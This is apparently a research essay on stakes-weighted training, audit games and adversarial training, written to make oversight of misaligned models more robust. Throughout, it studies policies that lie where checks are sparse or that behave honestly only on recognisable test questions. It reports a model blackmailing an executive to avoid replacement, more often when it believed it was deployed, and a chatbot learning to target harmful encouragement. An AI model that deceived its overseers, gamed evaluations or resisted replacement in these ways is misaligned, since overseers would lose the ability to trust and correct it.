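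The attacker in Kiekintveld and colleagues' model chooses a single target, so the defender can leave the less valuable ones unguarded. The parallel with guards fails here because a policy can lie on every question that the judge ignores. If the judge stopped checking routine answers, the policy could lie on all of them without using any of the loss budget, and the harm would be 0.98. Every class therefore needs at least some random checks.

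*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to assign human and AI reviewers to subjects such as coding and medicine. Medical errors do more harm than coding errors, though they may be less frequent. According to the paper, a central technical challenge is setting payoffs that reflect rare disasters instead of average error, so the proposal is also vulnerable to wrong estimates of the stakes.

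A judge who responds to incentives complicates the allocation further. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a game between a solver, which can gain by misbehaving, and an auditor, which pays a cost for each check. At the game's mixed equilibrium,

audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving / solver's loss if caught,

honesty rate = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

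If the solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 2 when caught, the auditor checks half the answers at equilibrium. Raising the solver's loss to 10 reduces checking to 10% but doesn't change how often the solver is honest. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch does make the solver more honest. If the auditor loses 1 for each check and nothing for a false alarm, raising that reward from 10 to 100 raises the honesty rate from 90% to 99%. Agarwal and colleagues add that models in training may not settle at this equilibrium, and they propose adjusting the rewards during training.

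Multiplying rewards by stakes also increases punishments, so it could weaken checking in the same way. The risk is greatest on high-stakes questions that the model nearly always answers honestly, because a judge who earns rewards by finding errors would seldom find any. A developer could plant known errors among those answers so that careful checking still earns the judge rewards.

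## Whether stakes-weighted training works in practice

The harm bound for stakes-weighting holds only if the weighted loss is within the budget on new questions as well as training questions. This is hard to achieve when there are few high-stakes questions to learn from. A developer can give the existing ones more weight by multiplying their loss or reward, or can collect or write more of them. Both methods give the same weighted average in theory, but they affect a real model very differently.

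### How much a weighted example is worth

Suppose a developer takes a million ordinary questions from the three-class example and gives the classes weights of 1, 5 and 1,000. The 1,000 high-stakes questions then carry 48% of the total weight, so the average depends heavily on a few examples and is noisy. If every example has the same random variation σ², the weighted average has a variance of σ²Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². A plain average of n examples has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*:

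n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 2,075,000² / 1,001,455,000 ≈ 4,300.

The million weighted questions therefore measure the weighted loss about as precisely as 4,300 questions drawn directly from the weighted distribution.

Almost all the noise comes from the high-stakes class. If the developer added another 980,000 routine questions and halved the weight of every routine question to keep the same mix, the effective sample size would rise by only two. Adding 1,000 new high-stakes questions and halving the weight of every high-stakes question would double it, to about 8,600. Copying the existing high-stakes questions would not reduce the noise.

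The formula describes how well a sample measures a loss, not how well a neural network learns from that sample. A network may do better than the formula suggests if honesty on routine questions carries over to high-stakes ones, but it may also do worse because a large network can memorise 1,000 examples.

### Loss weights that fade

Loss weights can stop mattering as training continues. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted versions agreed on the label, compared with 78% for networks that differed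 only in their random starting point.

The same thing happened when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. Penalising large parameters and using batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network, each restored part of the effect of weighting. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not restore it. Removing examples of one class, unlike giving them less weight, had a lasting effect.

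The reason is that a network can fit all its training examples. Once it classifies every one correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. The usual loss on a correctly classified example is roughly e^(−m), where the margin m measures confidence. With a weight w, the loss becomes

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 1,000 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 1,000, or about 7. This reduction matters a lot when margins are around 5 but very little once they have grown to 500.

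Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, developed a formal theory of why the weights' effect fades, based on margins and how gradient descent works. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that, for linear classifiers, weights keep their effect if the loss falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. If the loss is 1/m³, where m is the margin, a weight of 1,000 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 10, however large the margin becomes. Experiments with neural networks supported this. Stopping training early also helps preserve the weights' effect, because the margins have less time to grow.

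These results concern classifiers trained on fixed labels. In an oversight game, the model keeps writing new answers and the judge keeps scoring them, but a related problem remains. If the model already answers all 1,000 high-stakes training questions honestly, it has no lost reward to recover on them, even when each is weighted by 1,000. The weights then can't correct dishonest answers to high-stakes questions outside the training set.

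### Good training results on rare groups can mislead

Sagawa and colleagues found this gap when they tested group DRO, which trains a model to do well on its worst group. In one task, a network told waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird against a land background. In another, a network recognised blond hair, and blond men were the rarest group. In the third, a language model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, followed from it or did neither. Models trained in the ordinary way classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, but performed poorly on new examples from the worst group.

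| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO stopped early | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

On two of the three tasks, group DRO made almost no difference unless training stopped early. A model that stops training early cannot fit every training example, so the weights on each group influence where it makes its mistakes. A strong penalty on large parameters worked about as well on the two image tasks but did not help on the sentence-pair task. Average accuracy was 1 to 4 percentage points lower than with ordinary training.

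Even with a strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group of birds was 15.4 percentage points lower on new photographs than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To account for this gap, Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant. In a million ordinary questions from the three-class example, this added term would be 31 times larger for high-stakes questions than for routine ones.

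Recent experiments with language models have found smaller gains. Panaganti and colleagues tested their automatic grouping method on competition mathematics in what they call a toy study, and accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. Fixed groups based on problem type gave 37.7%, but the training weights concentrated on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for the automatic method.

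Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, adapt group DRO to training on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. Their method also prepares the model for changes in the wording of questions and for wrongly marked pairs. They report that it matched or outperformed earlier methods when the questions or preferences changed after training. They also prove a limit on how far the trained parameters can be from the ideal ones. This limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples from that group. The proof covers only a simplified kind of model, but like the effective sample size, it implies that adding routine questions cannot make up for having too few high-stakes ones.

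### Training against the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to reinforcement learning to improve a language model's worst answers. The model learns from the lowest-scoring fraction α of its answers instead of from all of them.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared models trained this way for different values of α. Their main experiments used a very small model with 70 million parameters. The next table compares training on the worst 10% of answers with training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

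| Task | Worst 20% of answers, trained on worst 10% | Worst 20% of answers, trained on worst 90% | Worst 80% of answers, trained on worst 10% | Worst 80% of answers, trained on worst 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic language | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Avoiding harmful replies | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst answers improved them on every task. It made typical answers worse only on film reviews, where the apparent drop of 0.10 may be noise because scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. Liu and colleagues also trained a model that takes α as an input, so a developer could ask for more caution in medical advice than in casual conversation without training two models.

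This method gives little protection against strategic concentration, because it takes the worst fraction of answers to each question separately. If a policy gives the same false answer every time it gets a particular high-stakes question, intending to deceive, the worst 10% of its answers to that question are no worse than the rest. The method therefore gives the question no more weight than ordinary training would. It is better suited to a model that usually answers a question well but occasionally gives a terrible answer.

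*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the full range of a model's harm scores with those of a reference model. Ideally, the new model does better at every level, from its mildest replies to its worst. The paper reports less harmful replies than those from a method that limits only average harm, including on an unfamiliar test set, with comparable helpfulness. However, the training constraint adds up the improvements and ignores any level at which the new model does worse. A model could therefore meet the constraint through large improvements on ordinary replies even if its worst replies became more harmful. Developers can guard against this by using a weighted version of the constraint that emphasises the worst replies.

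A tail objective can also be combined with a game between models. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) analyses a game in which two models compete to write the answer a judge prefers, and each guards against unfavourable opponents. For a broad class of risk measures, the players have the same policy at equilibrium, so a developer can train one model against itself. But estimating risk from m sampled answers can introduce an error proportional to 1/m, which remains after further training unless it is corrected separately.

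### Making failures common enough to learn from

Weighting errors by their stakes doesn't help with a failure that never appears in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad answers, so it has fewer chances to unlearn the ones that remain.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, get around this by training a second model to produce answers that the first might give and the judge would score badly. Write p(y) for the probability that the main model gives answer y and r(y) for its reward. The second model learns to produce answers with probability roughly proportional to

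p(y) · e^(−βr(y)),

where a larger β puts more emphasis on low rewards. Training then lowers the main model's probability of giving these answers, while continuing to reward its good ones.

In a small demonstration, the main model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability of an offensive word. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it while barely lowering the average reward. In larger tests on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, the new method balanced average reward against bad answers better than penalizing bad answers more heavily in the reward did. It used half as many updates to the main model, because the other half of the sampling went to the second model.

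Zhao and colleagues expect less benefit when the main model is still improving quickly. If the main model gives very few bad answers at the start, the second model may have too little to learn from. They add that a capable model trained to produce harmful answers would be dangerous if someone stole it. The method searches for bad answers to questions the developer already has, so it doesn't help when a dangerous question is missing from training.

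### Training on failures that people search for

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier project in which researchers had people search for inputs on which a model failed and then trained the model on them, a method known as adversarial training. The task was to add a sentence to a story without injuring any of the characters. One model wrote the sentences, and a classifier filtered out those it labeled as describing an injury. Any injury the classifier missed counted as a catastrophe.

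The researchers started with 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe, and GPT-3 paraphrased these passages to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. The final classifier trained on about 19,000 of these adversarial examples.

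| Measure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious completions missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Failures became harder to find, but the random test showed no improvement. With only two misses, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could have missed a large change in either direction. The low rate came mainly from a strict threshold, which rejected any completion the classifier scored as more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious, including around a quarter of harmless completions. This was acceptable because the story generator could try again, but there may be no other good answer to a difficult high-stakes question.

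The team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. After publication, one researcher used the tool to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The search took about 40 minutes, and the final classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The contractors had only needed to find something that counted as an injury, so most of their examples were borderline and the classifier had seen few blatant failures. The researchers had also updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool. They suspected that the classifier had made much of its apparent progress by learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

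They concluded that a future project should seek out the worst failures, retrain much more often, and choose a task in which doing harm requires skill. Their classifier could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, so its failures are weak evidence about a capable model that knowingly gives harmful answers.

### Constructed examples that look like tests

A misaligned model could also answer honestly when it sees signs that a developer wrote a high-stakes question for training, and lie only when the question is real.

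Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes experiments in which models worked as agents at fictional companies, and some acted against their employers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, highlights that it did so in 55% of the runs in which it said it was really deployed, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated.

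The difference in this comparison is large enough that a developer shouldn't assume good behaviour in obvious tests will carry over to real use. It doesn't prove that believing a scenario is real causes blackmail, because the researchers did not assign the beliefs at random, and what a model writes about its situation may not match what its behaviour depends on. For its 2026 follow-up, Anthropic took its main examples from runs where the model did not say it was being evaluated. Some other runs showed signs that the model was aware of being evaluated, and the company says choosing examples this way is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

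The three-class example shows how much stakes-weighting could weaken if the model recognises constructed questions. Suppose the loss budget is still 0.001 and high-stakes questions make up 48% of training, but most of them are constructed and the model can tell. It answers those honestly and lies only on high-stakes questions that look real. In use, all high-stakes questions look real.

| Share of high-stakes training questions that the model recognises as constructed | Share of high-stakes questions in use on which it can lie | Harm from those lies per question |
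|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| 90% | 4% | 0.04 |
| 99% | 41% | 0.41 |
| 99.6% or more | All | 1 |

Convincing constructed questions are therefore far more useful than a large number of obviously artificial ones. The most direct remedy is to train on real cases, such as conversations like those in OpenAI's simulated deployments, where new models rarely showed signs of suspecting a test. But few real conversations are high-stakes. Asking the model for many answers to each high-stakes conversation would help expose rare lies, but it wouldn't add new kinds of question.

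Another approach is to keep improving the constructed cases. Ziegler's team thought that with more rounds of training, the classifier would learn to catch obviously artificial examples, so contractors would have to write ones that looked like ordinary text. For high-stakes questions, someone would have to check regularly whether the model can still tell constructed cases from real ones. A model that hides this ability could pass that check too.

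### When the judge prefers the wrong answer

Constructed and real examples both need a judge, and giving high-stakes questions more weight also amplifies the judge's mistakes on them. Suppose the judge prefers the wrong answer to 2% of high-stakes questions, and a dishonest answer to any of these earns 0.5 more reward than an honest one. If the model can tell which questions they are, it can earn more reward by answering them dishonestly.

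Without weighting, these questions make up 0.002% of training. Answering them all honestly adds 0.00001 to the loss, which is 1% of the loss budget, so a fully honest model still counts as nearly optimal. Under stakes-weighting, they make up nearly 1% of training, and answering them all honestly adds 0.0048, almost five times the budget. To stay within the budget, the model has to answer at least 79% of them wrongly. This causes harm of at least 0.016 per question, more than twice the worst case under stakes-weighting with a judge who never prefers a wrong answer. Even a model with no hidden goal would learn to give these wrong answers if training succeeded.

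The danger is smaller if the model can't distinguish the questions the judge gets wrong from similar ones the judge gets right. The model then has to treat these high-stakes questions alike, and honesty earns more reward as long as the judge is right about most of them. But in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a chatbot learned to identify the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement, so developers can't rely on a model being unable to make such distinctions.

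The most obvious precaution is to improve the judge before raising the weights. Ziegler and colleagues' definition of high-stakes reliability assumes that someone can recognise a catastrophe in any new example during training, though this may be too expensive in everyday use. Two contractors checked each passage from the final attack, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers treated uncertain training examples as injurious.

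Developers can check high-stakes examples carefully when there are few of them. In the weighted set of a million questions, experts could review all 1,000 high-stakes ones, which make up only 0.1% of the data but carry nearly half the weight. Experts can still miss the same errors as the judge, particularly on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

Jian and Yang's method offers some protection against the remaining errors because it allows for wrongly marked pairs. It assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the judge's preferences on any pair of answers could be reversed, and trains the model for the worst case. With ρ = 0.1, training stops raising the model's confidence that the marked answer is better once it reaches 90%. This limits how strongly the model learns from any single verdict, so an occasional mistake with a large weight does less damage. But if the judge always gets a question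 wrong, the model still learns to prefer the wrong answer, with up to 90% confidence.

A developer who suspects this kind of error could leave the affected questions out of training until the judge improves. That is better than rewarding wrong answers, but it lets a misaligned model lie on those questions without increasing its training loss.
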